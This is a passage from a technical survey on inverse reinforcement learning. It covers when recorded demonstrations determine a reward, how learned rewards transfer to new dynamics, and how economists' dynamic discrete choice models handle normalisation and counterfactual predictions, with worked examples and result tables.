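*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) directly measures how similarly the learned and true rewards rank trajectories, on a scale from −1 to 1. Its method scored 0.72 for walking and 0.63 for a standing humanoid, higher than the other methods compared, but 0.60 for a running cheetah, where an older method scored 0.88. The trajectories came from training, so these scores do not show how well the learned reward ranks behaviour that no policy produced. In robotics, *Robometer* (2026) combines comparisons between trajectories with progress labels from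 expert demonstrations, which lets a general reward model learn from failed attempts too.

Rankings are less useful in long tasks. *SPLASH!* (2025) attributes T-REX's failures in games such as Hero partly to the difficulty of comparing recordings that show different subtasks. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) questions D-REX's assumption that more noise always means worse performance, and instead infers different skill levels from the data.

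*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) replaces rankings with a stated limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best return. The method keeps the rewards that satisfy all the limits, then picks one that separates the demonstrators most clearly from a poor baseline policy.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues tested their method on a 20 by 20 grid where each demonstrator knew about only one of 20 shortcuts. They measured how far the truly best policy fell short of optimal under the recovered reward. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, this loss fell from 0.389 to 0.043 with their method but stayed near 0.55 with a maximum entropy method. Demonstrators who are all poor can therefore reveal a good reward together if they have different gaps in their knowledge. The method depends on the stated limits, which may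 be unknown in practice. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues also prove that maximum entropy and ranking methods can retain a fixed error even when the data are good enough to make their own method's error arbitrarily small.

### Telling a better policy from a wrong reward

If the recordings are the only evidence, a learner that has the right reward but departs from the demonstrations looks exactly like one with a wrong reward. The commuter may take the slow road out of habit or because it has a view of the river, and the same log of journeys fits both explanations. Similarly, Syed and Schapire's bad driver may actually want to hit cars. A high score does not prove that the learner has the right reward either, as Q*bert shows.

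Further evidence can separate the explanations if they predict different results. If the commuter compared a usual journey with one that the learner chose, and preferred the learner's, that would suggest that the habit was a mistake. The comparison has to include the learner's new behaviour, because ranking only the original recordings cannot show whether anything is better than the best of them. For the running robots, a single comparison between 3 and 4 metres per second could distinguish the reward that keeps rising from the one that peaks.

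Another test is to remove the suspected cause of the mistake. If the commuter switches roads after learning the two travel times, ignorance was the likely cause, since someone who enjoys the river would have no reason to switch. Similarly, a demonstrator in the grid who just didn't know about a shortcut should start using it once told.

Changes with practice are weaker evidence. Brown and colleagues ranked recordings by when a learning agent produced them, and on most of the robot tasks this worked about as well as using true rankings. But that agent was training on the true reward, so its later attempts were likely to be better. A commuter's route may change over the years because of fatigue or a new taste in scenery. A learner that assumed steady improvement would mistake either change for progress.

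## Transfer to an environment that works differently

When the dynamics change, a cloned policy still takes the same actions in the same states, whereas an engineer with a recovered reward can compute a new policy. How well that policy performs depends on how much of the reward the original demonstrations determined.

### What one environment leaves open

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that even unlimited recordings of a soft-optimal demonstrator leave n of the reward's numbers undetermined, where n is the number of states. With k actions, the reward consists of nk numbers, but the policy provides only n(k − 1) independent facts about them, because the probabilities in each state must add up to one. With 20 states and five actions, the demonstrations provide 80 independent facts about 100 unknown numbers.

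The n open numbers are the state values V(s) in the earlier formula for all compatible rewards:

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′)]

The demonstrator's choices depend only on Q values, which combine the immediate reward with the value of what follows. A driver who often turns on to the coast road may enjoy the turn itself or the view further along. Both explanations predict the same driving as long as the turn leads to the coast, but if roadworks divert it inland, only a driver who enjoys the turn itself would still have a reason to take it.

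### A boat on two seas

A second environment can distinguish between the two explanations. Suppose a boat spends each day at one of two islands, East or West, and every evening the skipper either drops anchor or sets sail. The true reward is 1 for a day at West and 0 for a day at East, whatever the skipper does in the evening. The skipper's policy is soft-optimal at temperature 1, with discount factor γ = 0.9.

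In the first sea, the current is so strong that the boat is at East the next day with probability 0.75 whether the skipper anchors or sails. The skipper therefore does each half the time. An observer learns that the skipper finds anchoring and sailing equally rewarding in themselves, but learns nothing about which island the skipper prefers.

In the second sea, the boat is at East the next day with a probability of 0.25, except that dropping anchor at East always keeps it there. The skipper now drops anchor at East on only 29 per cent of evenings, which implies that sailing has a Q value 0.916 higher. The first sea has ruled out a liking for sailing itself, so the gap must come from the future. Sailing raises the chance of waking up at West by 0.75, which gives

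0.9 × 0.75 × ( V(West) − V(East) ) = 0.916

The difference in value is therefore 1.357. Part of this comes from the entropy bonus, which is 0.693 at West, where the choice has no effect, and 0.337 at East. Subtracting the difference between the two bonuses, 0.356, leaves the correct reward difference of 1.00 between the islands. The observer still can't tell rewards of 1 and 0 from rewards of 11 and 10, because adding a constant to both rewards never changes a choice here.

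### The rank condition

The same reasoning works for any two environments in which demonstrators pursue the same reward. Each environment has its own version of the formula for r(s, a), with its own policy, dynamics and state values. Setting the two versions equal gives nk equations in 2n unknown state values. Cao and colleagues prove that two environments determine the reward up to a constant if adding a constant is the only change to the reward that leaves the demonstrators' policies unchanged in both.

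Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a test that a computer can run. The test is to write the coefficients of the equations as a matrix and compute its rank, which is the number of linearly independent columns. The rank must be 2n − 1, one less than 2n because of the constant, which is 3 for the boat. If the two environments are identical, the rank is only n. Rolland and colleagues prove that a rank of 2n − 1 is necessary and sufficient. The test uses only the dynamics and discount factors, so an experimenter who knows these can run it before recording any demonstrations.

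Two demonstrators in one environment can also be enough if one is more patient than the other and the actions have sufficiently varied effects. A patient and an impatient skipper would reveal the reward in the second sea, but not in the first, where the actions have no effect. Rolland and colleagues note that the same condition on the actions' effects allows a single demonstrator to reveal a reward that depends only on the state.

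These results assume the reward for a given state and action is the same in both environments. In the corridor with three buttons, the reward could depend on the button and the room together, so the learner needed at least four wirings.

Some rewards cannot be fully determined from demonstrations, however many environments the demonstrators act in. Rolland and colleagues prove this for tasks with an exogenous variable, such as the weather or the stock market, which neither the agent's actions nor the rest of the state affects. A farmer who hates rain and one who loves it may plant identical crops, because neither can change the weather. This ambiguity is harmless in any new environment where the farmer still cannot control the weather, but it matters if the farmer can move to a drier region. Transfer to a particular environment therefore does not require full recovery of the reward. It is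 enough that every change to the reward that is harmless in all the training environments is also harmless in the new one.

### Environments that differ only slightly

The rank condition is a yes-or-no test that assumes the observer knows the demonstrators' policies exactly. It can hold even when an observer who has only recordings would need a lot of data to tell two rewards apart. In the boat example, suppose the anchor in the second sea is weak and raises the chance of staying at East only from 0.25 to 0.35. The rank is still 3, but the skipper now drops anchor at East on 48 per cent of evenings, and a skipper with the opposite reward, who loses 1 for each day at West, would do so on 52 per cent. An observer would need about 1,800 evenings at East to tell them apart with 98 per cent confidence. With the anchor that always holds, the two skippers drop anchor on 29 and 77 per cent of evenings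 respectively, and about 20 evenings are enough.

The example is adapted from Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, who add a third environment to show the cost of confusing the two. In boat terms, the anchor always holds at East, and every other choice leads to West. A policy trained on the opposite reward drops anchor at East 96 per cent of the time. Its loss is 4.81, compared with a best possible score of about 16.2, both including the bonus for entropy. (The printed formula puts the effective choice at West, which would give a loss of about 1.1. The reported 4.81 matches the version described here.)

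Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no test with an angle. Leaving constants aside, each sea narrows the boat's possible rewards to a line, and the true reward is where the two lines cross. Sampling error widens each line into a band. The bands overlap in a small patch if they cross at a wide angle, but if they are nearly parallel they overlap in a long sliver, which can contain rewards far from the true one. The angle θ between the lines is 36 degrees with the strong anchor and 3.8 degrees with the weak one. With more states, the lines become higher-dimensional spaces with several angles between them. The smallest angle is always zero because both spaces contain the constant rewards, so the relevant angle is the second smallest.

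They prove that if each demonstrator is within e of optimal under the recovered reward, the loss in any new environment is at most

e / ( C sin²(θ/2) )

If C stayed the same, weakening the anchor would make this guarantee about 85 times looser. C can also be extremely small. For soft-optimal demonstrators, the bound contains a factor of exp(2R / ((1 − γ)τ)), where R is the largest reward and τ the temperature. With R = 1, γ = 0.9 and τ = 1, this factor is e²⁰, or about 485 million. The theorem is more useful for comparing pairs of environments than for predicting the actual loss.

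Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour ran a simulation whose results agreed qualitatively with the theorem. Two demonstrators crossed a grid, one in a north wind and one in an east wind, while the wind's strength and the number of demonstrations were varied. When stronger winds made the two environments more different, the recovered reward worked better both in a south wind and in still air with the effects of the actions swapped.

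They also prove a more limited guarantee for demonstrations from a single environment. It covers only new environments with similar dynamics, and part of the bound on the loss comes from the difference in dynamics, which more demonstrations cannot reduce.

### Choosing where to ask for demonstrations

A robotics laboratory can change a table's friction in minutes, but each demonstration takes a skilled operator's time. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets the learner pick each demonstration's environment from a fixed list.

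The rule uses the curvature matrix, which measures how much an environment's demonstrations reveal about each direction in the space of reward weights. For each direction, it divides the information the environment would add by the information the learner already has. The largest of these ratios is the environment's information gain. Suppose the learner has 50 units of information about a driver's weight on speed and 2 about the weight on comfort. A motorway would add 5 units about speed, a gain of 5/50 = 0.1. A bumpy lane would add 1 unit about comfort, a gain of 1/2 = 0.5. The learner therefore chooses the lane for the next demonstration, even though the motorway would add more information in total.

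Villin and colleagues prove that the loss in each listed environment is at most that environment's information gain times a factor common to all of them. The guarantee is therefore weakest in the environment with the largest gain, and a demonstration there tightens it. The proof requires a fairly accurate first estimate of the reward, so the learner begins with a warm-up, going through the environments in turn.

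For a new environment that is not on the list, the bound on the loss has two parts. Up to logarithmic factors, it is proportional to

d⋆d / N + B² g

N is the total number of demonstrations, and d is the number of independent directions that the listed environments reveal. d⋆ is d adjusted for noise in the demonstrations. The first part shrinks in proportion to 1/N, at a rate that does not depend on the length of the list. The second part is a bias. B limits the size of the reward weights, and g measures how strongly good behaviour in the new environment depends on directions that no listed environment reveals. For example, if every listed road is equally light and the new one has a tunnel, the driver's unknown weight on daylight causes such a bias. Choosing well from the list reduces only the first part, and reducing the bias requires a list that reveals more of the directions that matter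 in the new environment.

### Tests on random decision problems

Villin and colleagues tested the method on random problems with 20 states and five actions. They built four kinds of list, each with ten environments, and called them equivalent, similar, uniformly diverse and arbitrarily diverse. In the arbitrarily diverse lists, some environments were much more unusual than others. Each learner received 100 demonstrations of 100 steps.

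When the environments were equivalent, imitation and the reward-learning methods all performed similarly. Each environment provided the same information about the reward, so choosing between environments gave no advantage. As the lists of environments became more varied, the methods that learned from a single environment began to perform worse than the others.

The hardest test used 1,000 unseen environments, with random transitions in place of the predictable ones on the lists. The table gives the worst loss across these environments, multiplied by 100. For the reward methods, including GAIL, the researchers computed a new policy for each environment, while the two imitation methods each kept one policy throughout.

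| Method | Demonstrations from | Uniformly diverse list | Arbitrarily diverse list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active selection, no warm-up | Chosen environments | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active selection after a warm-up | Chosen environments | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Earlier environment-design method | Chosen environments | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Reward learning, environments in turn | All ten | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward learning | One environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
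| GAIL's signal used as a reward | One environment | 26.62 | 96.06 |
| Cloned policy | One environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Robust imitation (RIME) | Several environments | 4.91 | 24.47 |

Active selection did best on both kinds of list. But the cloned policy beat the reward learned from one environment on both, scoring 15.05 against 18.18 on one and 20.01 against 24.36 on the other. This is the table's fairest comparison between copying and reward learning, because the two methods had the same kind of data. An engineer with demonstrations from only one of these environments would have done better to copy them and ignore the change in dynamics than to learn a reward from them.

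On the arbitrarily diverse lists, even a reward learned from all ten environments in turn scored only slightly better than the clone (19.59 versus 20.01, where lower is better). On these lists, the choice of environments mattered more than whether the learner recovered a reward.

On the uniformly diverse lists, training in varied environments reduced imitation's loss almost as much as learning a reward did. RIME, which trains a single policy to imitate demonstrators in several environments, had a loss of 4.91, compared with 2.86 for the best reward learner and 15.05 for the clone. It did not recover a reward or adjust to the new dynamics. On the arbitrarily diverse lists, however, it did worse than the clone.

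GAIL's result is less surprising, because its signal was never meant to train new policies. All the losses are small in absolute terms. Even GAIL's is below 1, in tasks where a random policy could collect several points.

The angles between environments did not predict which lists would work best. The researchers aimed for 45 degrees on the uniformly diverse lists, but the average was only 0.03 radians, or about 2 degrees. The arbitrarily diverse lists averaged 0.57 radians, or about 33 degrees, yet rewards from those lists transferred worse. The theorem about angles concerns pairs of environments, and in a list of ten, a third environment can resolve ambiguity about the reward that remains after two others. This may explain why lists with small angles did well, but it doesn't explain why lists with large angles did worse.

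The warm-up was unnecessary in these tests. On the arbitrarily diverse lists, the worst loss over the training environments rose steadily with the share of demonstrations used for the warm-up. Using a third of them raised this loss by about 15 per cent, and taking turns throughout roughly tripled it.

### Learning from mazes without a solution

A second test used lists of 100 mazes, each on a 7-by-7 grid. The agent earned a reward for waiting at any of three goals, which had different values. Without a warm-up, active selection needed 20 demonstrations to reach the loss that taking turns reached with 100.

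About a third of the mazes had no open route to any goal, and the active learner often chose these. If the goals are out of reach but the rest of the maze is open, a soft-optimal demonstrator wanders at random. An imitator would learn only to wander, but the active learner can infer that no reachable cell is better than any other. This rules out many rewards that would be consistent with a successful run to a goal.

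The method assumes that the demonstrator is soft-optimal at a known temperature from the start in each new environment. A program can satisfy this assumption, but a person in an unfamiliar maze might wander because they have not yet learned that the goals are blocked. The tests used only small environments with a finite number of states, and rewards that were weighted sums of known features. It is still unknown whether the savings carry over to human demonstrators or large environments.

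### The average of the compatible rewards

If only one environment is available, the learner must choose among the compatible rewards without further evidence. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) compares three ways of doing this. Many methods pick any compatible reward, with no guarantee that it is close to the true one. A cautious method picks the policy with the smallest worst-case loss across the compatible rewards. The third option is to pick the policy with the smallest average loss across them.

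Suppose three rewards are compatible with the demonstrations. In the new environment, turning left is better than turning right by 1 under two of them and worse by 1.5 under the third. The cautious choice is to turn right, which can lose at most 1 rather than 1.5. But turning left is better on average, by (1 + 1 − 1.5)/3 ≈ 0.17.

Minimising the average loss is simple because a policy's return is a weighted sum of rewards, so its average return under many reward functions equals its return under their average. The learner can therefore average the compatible reward functions into what Lazzati and Metelli call the centroid, then find the best policy for it.

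The set of compatible rewards is infinitely large, so it needs limits before it has an average. An obvious choice is to allow every reward between −1 and 1, but this favours some policies over others before the learner has seen any demonstrations. Lazzati and Metelli instead limit the state values and advantages, which gives every policy equal weight in the original environment, though not necessarily in a new one. For a soft-optimal demonstrator, the policy fixes the advantages, and each V(s) can be anything between −c and c. These values average to zero, so both V terms drop out of the formula for compatible rewards, leaving

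centroid = log π(a | s)

This is the myopic reward that reproduces a cloned policy, so a careful attempt to transfer a reward from one environment, with no other information, results in the same behavior as cloning. This may help explain why cloning beat single-environment reward learning in the random problems, where the true reward for each state and action was a random number, with no pattern for a learner to exploit. In a task where the reward depends only on the state, a learner that knows this can do much better, as AIRL did in the maze with the moved wall.

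Lazzati and Metelli compute an ordinary optimal policy for the centroid instead of deploying the clone. This policy can satisfy new constraints, such as forbidden cells. They also prove that it is optimal for the true reward in the original environment, so it leaves out the demonstrator's random slips. It can still perform poorly in a new environment. In their grid test, they reversed the effect of every arrow, so that pressing left moved the agent right. The policies tended to repeat the demonstrated key presses, which would be appropriate if the demonstrator liked pressing those keys but not if the demonstrator wanted to reach a particular place.

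### One source and one target

An engineer may know enough about a task to choose a better representative than the average. In a hospital, for example, the engineer might assume a reward for giving no treatment in each state. Fixing the reward of one action in every state removes the n open numbers, but if the assumption is wrong, more data will not correct it. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), takes an assumption of this kind as given and studies how errors from limited data carry over to the new environment.

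The usual approach estimates the reward from the source environment, then treats that estimate as exact while computing a policy for the target. Hao and colleagues propose solving both problems together, so that the source estimate can adjust to the target equations. They prove that this removes the leading effect of the error that arises when the fitted source values do not quite satisfy the source equations. Errors in the estimated dynamics of either environment remain.

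With n₁ recorded steps from the source and n₂ from the target, both methods have a guarantee of the form

squared error in target Q values ≤ C₁/√n₁ + C₂/√n₂

where C₁ and C₂ include logarithmic terms. The bound on the policy's loss is proportional to the square root of the right-hand side, so halving it takes 16 times as much data from both environments. The constants also grow if the recordings rarely include the situations that the best target policy would meet. For the joint method, this applies to the source recordings too.

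Hao and colleagues tested the methods on a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and eight actions. They changed how patients respond to treatment in the target environment, and used 2,500 source episodes and 25,000 target episodes. The third method starts from the two-stage solution and learns a joint correction to it. These results are for the lowest target temperature they tried, 0.05.

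| Method | Loss of the target policy | Squared error in target state values | Squared error in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two stages | 0.171 | 83.4 | 5.63 |
| Joint | 0.168 | 6.7 | 4.76 |
| Two stages with a joint correction | 0.168 | 6.4 | 18.62 |

Solving the problems jointly reduced the error in the state values by 92 per cent but the policy's loss by less than 2 per cent. The two-stage method chose nearly the same treatments as the others, and most of its error was in estimating how valuable those treatments were. The joint method would therefore give a doctor much better predictions of how well a patient is likely to do, but only slightly better treatment recommendations.

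Even in a new environment, the method with the least accurate reward did not have the worst policy. The corrected method had more than three times the reward error of the two-stage method, but its policy was slightly better. Hao and colleagues attribute the reward error to the no-treatment action. The method computes the reward for every other action by comparison with that one, so a mistake about the value of no treatment in some state shifts all the rewards in that state.

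## Predicting behaviour after a change: results from economics

Economists also infer rewards from recorded choices, mostly to predict how people and firms would respond to a new tax, subsidy or rule. They call rewards payoffs and their models dynamic discrete choice models. The standard example is John Rust's 1987 model of a manager who decides when to replace the engines of a fleet of buses. The state is an engine's mileage. Replacing the engine costs a lump sum and resets the mileage, while keeping it means paying the running costs of an older engine. The economist sees the mileages and the replacements but must infer the costs.

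### One model with two explanations

A manager may replace one engine and keep another with the same mileage. In Rust's model, both choices can be optimal because each action has an extra payoff, called a shock, that the manager sees and the economist does not. For example, an odd noise from an engine might raise the payoff from replacing it. The manager picks the action with the highest sum of Q(s, a) and its shock.

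The shocks come from a Gumbel distribution. If they are independent, with mean zero and scale 1, the probability that action a has the highest total equals π(a | s) in the maximum causal entropy model, and the average highest total equals V(s) in that model. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the two models are equivalent. Given the same reward, dynamics and discount factor, they have the same Q values, policy and distribution of trajectories, so no number of recordings can distinguish them.

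The explanation still matters to someone who wants to improve on the demonstrator. Take a single choice between rewards of 1 and 0, where the demonstrator picks the better action 73 per cent of the time. If the other choices are mistakes, a machine that always takes the better action raises the average reward from 0.73 to 1. If they are responses to shocks, the demonstrator's average reward is log(e + 1) = 1.31, shocks included, and the machine's is only 1. An engineer who wants to correct a doctor's unusual decisions should first ask whether the doctor saw something that the records leave out.

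Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and find that they differ mainly in their computational and statistical methods and in their reasons for inferring rewards. Economists want to predict the effects of policies that may have no precedent, and to measure who gains and loses. Denmark, for example, has long taxed new cars heavily, so the tax had varied too little for economists to predict the effect of a lower one from past changes. They instead estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and used them to simulate the effects of other taxes. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning mostly want to train a capable agent. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips, and improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

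### Setting one action's payoff to zero

In the 1990s and early 2000s, economists proved that choices alone do not determine payoffs. They usually describe the payoffs that fit equally well by reference to one action, J. Let r_a be the list of rewards for action a in every state, P_a the matrix of transition probabilities for that action, and I the identity matrix. In Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, the family is

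r_a = A_a r_J + b_a

with A_a = (I − γP_a)(I − γP_J)⁻¹ and, for Gumbel shocks, b_a = log π_a − A_a log π_J. The recordings determine A_a and b_a once the economist has assumed a discount factor. They do not determine r_J. Any numbers will do for the reference action, because the formula then supplies rewards for the other actions that reproduce the observed choices exactly.

The usual fix, called a normalisation, is to set r_J to zero in every state, which leaves exactly one reward that fits. Rawat and Rust call this assumption "far from innocuous", because a wrong choice produces wrong rewards and possibly wrong predictions while the fit remains perfect. The discount factor is also an assumption. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) recounts Rust's 1994 result that choices do not determine it either without additional restrictions. For example,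 the driver behind the lorry might like the slow lane or might just be impatient.

### A firm that enters and leaves a market

Kalouptsidi and colleagues show the consequences with a simulated firm that decides each year whether to operate. Demand is good, average or bad in a given year, and the discount factor γ is 0.95. Entering the market costs 9. An operating firm makes a profit of 8 in a good year, after paying a fixed cost of 5.5. A firm that leaves sells its equipment for a scrap value of 10, and a firm that stays out earns nothing.

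Even if an economist knows a firm's choice probabilities exactly, and its profit before fixed costs from data on prices and sales, they still have to fix one more number by assumption. One common choice is to set the payoff of being inactive to zero in every state, which means assuming that the scrap value is zero. Another is to assume that the fixed cost is zero.

| Payoff | True | Scrap value set to zero | Fixed cost set to zero |
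|---|---|---|---|
| Enter | −9 | 0.5 | −113.5 |
| Stay in, good year | 8 | 7.5 | 13.5 |
| Leave | 10 | 0 | 120 |
| Stay out | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three columns imply the same behaviour. The second differs from the first by potential shaping, with a potential of 10 for a firm that is already in the market. Leaving therefore pays 10 less. Entering pays 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 more, which turns a cost of 9 into a gain of 0.5. Staying pays 10 − 9.5 = 0.5 less. The third column uses a potential of −110.

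Suppose the government pays 10 per cent of the entry cost, which is a true subsidy of 0.9. In the model with no scrap value, entry brings a gain of 0.5, so "reducing the entry cost by 10 per cent" lowers that gain to 0.45 and acts as a small tax. In the model with no fixed cost, the same change is a subsidy of 11.35.

| Prediction | Before the subsidy | True effect | Scrap value set to zero | Fixed cost set to zero |
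|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that an outside firm enters in a bad year | 73.0% | 80.3% | 72.5% | 99.8% |
| Chance that a firm in the market stays in an average year | 80.9% | 69.6% | 81.4% | 0.4% |
| Gain in value for an outside firm in a bad year | none | 5.5 | −0.3 | 89.8 |

The subsidy actually makes firms in the market more likely to leave, because returning later costs less. The first model predicts the wrong direction for every effect, except where the probabilities barely change, and the second overstates the effects so much that it predicts firms will enter and leave almost constantly. The economist could not have detected either error from held-out log-likelihood, because both models assign every recorded choice its true probability.

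If the government instead pays a fixed 0.9 to each entrant, all three models give the values in the "True effect" column. The economist can predict the effect of this subsidy without knowing the entry cost, the fixed cost or the scrap value.

### Why some predictions do not depend on the reward

This result suggests a success criterion between imitation performance and full reward recovery. A prediction is identified if every reward that fits the data leads to the same prediction. The modeller then needs to recover only what those rewards have in common.

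To see when this happens, take two rewards r and r′ that fit equally well. They differ by potential shaping averaged over the original dynamics:

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE_old[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

Adding a known amount g(s, a) to both sides leaves the shaping term as it was, so r + g and r′ + g still produce the same behaviour. If the dynamics change, however, only shaping averaged over the new dynamics is harmless. Rewriting the formula in those terms gives

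r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE_new[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s) + γ( E_old[Φ(s′)] − E_new[Φ(s′)] )

The last term is a real difference in incentives, and the modeller cannot remove it without knowing Φ.

Suppose that a new hazard destroys an operating firm's equipment with probability 0.2 each period, leaving the firm outside the market. In the model with no scrap value, Φ is 10 for a firm in the market and 0 otherwise. The last term is therefore 0.95 × (10 − 8) = 1.9 for operating and zero for staying out. The model overstates the payoff of operating by 1.9 per period because its rewards already include a scrap value that the firm may now lose. The model with no fixed cost understates the payoff of operating by 20.9.

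Percentage changes fail for a similar reason. Cutting only the entry cost by 10 per cent also removes 10 per cent of the shaping term for entry. In the model with no scrap value, the amount removed is 0.95, which turns the true subsidy of 0.9 into a tax of 0.05.

Kalouptsidi and colleagues give another argument that shows what the choices do determine. By the earlier formula, every reward that fits is log π(a | s) plus V(s) − γE[V(s′)]. If the demonstrator chose action a for ever, the V terms would cancel as potentials do in shaping, leaving only the V of the starting state, which is the same for every action. If W_a(s) is the total reward for always choosing a, and L_a(s) is the matching total of log π, then

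W_a(s) − W_J(s) = L_a(s) − L_J(s)

The right-hand side contains only choice probabilities and dynamics, which the modeller can estimate. A known addition to the rewards changes the left-hand side by a known amount, and the modeller can then calculate the new choice probabilities. If the dynamics change, however, the V terms no longer cancel.

In a market where every year is good, entering and staying for ever is worth −9 + 0.95 × 8 / 0.05 = 143 to the firm. It is also worth 143 with the scrap value set to zero (0.5 + 0.95 × 7.5 / 0.05) and with the fixed cost set to zero (−113.5 + 0.95 × 13.5 / 0.05). Staying out for ever is worth zero in all three models.

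The same holds for more complicated policies. In *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) prove that all rewards that fit give the same difference in return between any two policies, provided the dynamics and discount factor stay the same. Shaping shifts every policy's return equally, so a modeller can compare policies using log π(a | s) as the reward, without normalising it. In the corridor with three buttons, this reward is −0.408 for button 1 and −1.408 for button 2. The difference of 1 equals the true difference between rooms A and B.

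The cloned policy's reward can rank policies that the demonstrator never followed, as long as they operate in the demonstrator's environment. It is better suited to this than to transfer, where it does badly. Van der Laan and colleagues also derive confidence intervals for these policy comparisons that remain valid when flexible machine learning methods estimate the policy and the dynamics. Most flexible inverse reinforcement learning methods do not provide such intervals.

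### Safe and unsafe changes

The table applies these arguments to common kinds of change. "Safe" means that every reward that fits gives the same prediction, whatever the original dynamics. The last column refers to the gain or loss in the demonstrator's own value, which economists call the change in welfare.

| Change | Predicted choices | Predicted change in welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Add a known amount to any payoff | Safe | Safe |
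| Remove an option, with the same states and dynamics for the rest | Safe | Safe |
| Multiply all payoffs by the same known number | Safe | Unsafe |
| Change one action's payoff by a percentage | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Replace one group's payoff for some actions with another group's | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Change the dynamics | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Change the discount factor | Unsafe | Unsafe |

Kalouptsidi and colleagues consider linear changes to payoffs. They prove that all such changes, except known additions and changes to the overall scale or level, are safe only if the dynamics satisfy special conditions. For a change in the dynamics to be safe, A_a must stay the same for every action. A modeller can check this condition from the old and new transition probabilities, but most changes fail it.

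These rules explain why the corridor's button reward correctly predicted the demonstrator's choices when closing room A removed an option, but not when the rewiring changed the dynamics.

Whether a model can predict behaviour after a change can depend on how the modeller describes the change. If new bus engines cost 1,000 dollars more, the modeller adds a known amount to the cost of replacement. If the cost of replacement rises by 10 per cent, the modeller must know the original cost to work out the increase. Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that the prediction in this second case is not identified when the replacement cost may vary with mileage.

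The effect of adding an option is harder to predict than that of removing one, because it is identified only if the new option's payoff and dynamics are suitable combinations of existing ones. Comparing estimates across groups can also mislead. In a second simulated market, entry costs 6 instead of 9, so giving the first market the second one's entry cost should save each entrant 3. The estimated saving is only 1.1 when scrap values are set to zero in both markets, and 50.5 when fixed costs are set to zero instead. Comparing two people's rewards after applying the same normalisation to both could lead to the same error.

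Further assumptions can make an unsafe change safe. Kalouptsidi and colleagues changed the demand process so that good, average and bad years became equally likely. All three models correctly predicted that an outside firm would then enter 87 per cent of the time. The models assume that the scrap value, entry cost and fixed cost do not vary with demand, so the unknown potential depends only on whether the firm is in the market. Changing the demand process therefore does not affect the potential. If scrap values fall in bad years, the prediction is no longer guaranteed to be correct.

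When several firms compete, predictions may be wrong even when the change adds a known amount to payoffs. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization (2021)* explains that a firm responds to its rivals' choice probabilities much as it responds to the dynamics. A subsidy changes the rivals' behaviour, so each firm in effect faces new dynamics as well as new payoffs.

### A case with real farmers

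Kalouptsidi and colleagues also tested a normalisation on real data from fields in 515 American counties, where owners decide each year whether to plant crops. An earlier model had normalised the payoff for not planting by assuming that it does not depend on the field's history. To avoid this assumption, they estimated a second model that used the resale price of farmland to measure a field's value V. Once V is known, the rewards can be calculated from the owners' choices.

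With the normalisation, planting appeared to cost 722 dollars an acre if the field had crops the year before and 2,584 dollars if it did not. Leaving land fallow seemed to make it much more expensive to farm. With resale prices, the costs were 1,229 and 1,119 dollars, so a year's rest lowered the cost slightly, as one would expect if it restores the soil. A statistical test rejected the normalisation. The model with resale prices assumes that the price of land equals its value to the owner, and its estimates are imprecise.

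Both models predicted the same long-run response to higher crop returns, an elasticity of 0.57. The predictions had to match because the change affects only a part of the payoff that can be identified from the observed choices, and both models use the same estimate of that part.

The second prediction was for a fertiliser tax, represented as an increase in the cost of replanting equal to a tenth of the estimated benefit of a fallow year. (The printed formula has the opposite sign, but the reported results match this description.) In the normalised model the estimated benefit is negative, so the tax amounted to a subsidy. That model predicted 32 per cent more cropland, whereas the model with resale prices predicted less.

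### What a modeller should report

Readers cannot judge a prediction from a good fit and a table of estimated rewards alone. Gao (2026), in *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality*, recommends stating the normalisation, the full set of rewards from which it selects, and whether each reported prediction depends on the normalisation. A reader who sees only the normalised model cannot reconstruct the alternatives.

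A percentage change in a firm's value can depend on the normalisation even when the absolute change does not. Gao compares this to a temperature rise from 1°C to 11°C, which is 1,000 per cent in Celsius but 3.6 per cent in Kelvin. Suppose that the firm in the market is truly worth 50 and a fixed subsidy raises this by 4.5. The gain is 4.5 under every normalisation, but the starting value is 40 with the scrap value set to zero and 160 with the fixed cost set to zero. The gain is therefore 9 per cent of the true value, but 11 per cent under the first normalisation and 3 per cent under the second.

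If a prediction depends on the normalisation, the modeller can report a range. Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues show in *Partial Identification and Inference for Dynamic Models and Counterfactuals* that the possible values of a single-number prediction, such as an average gain in welfare, form an interval, and they provide a way to compute its endpoints.

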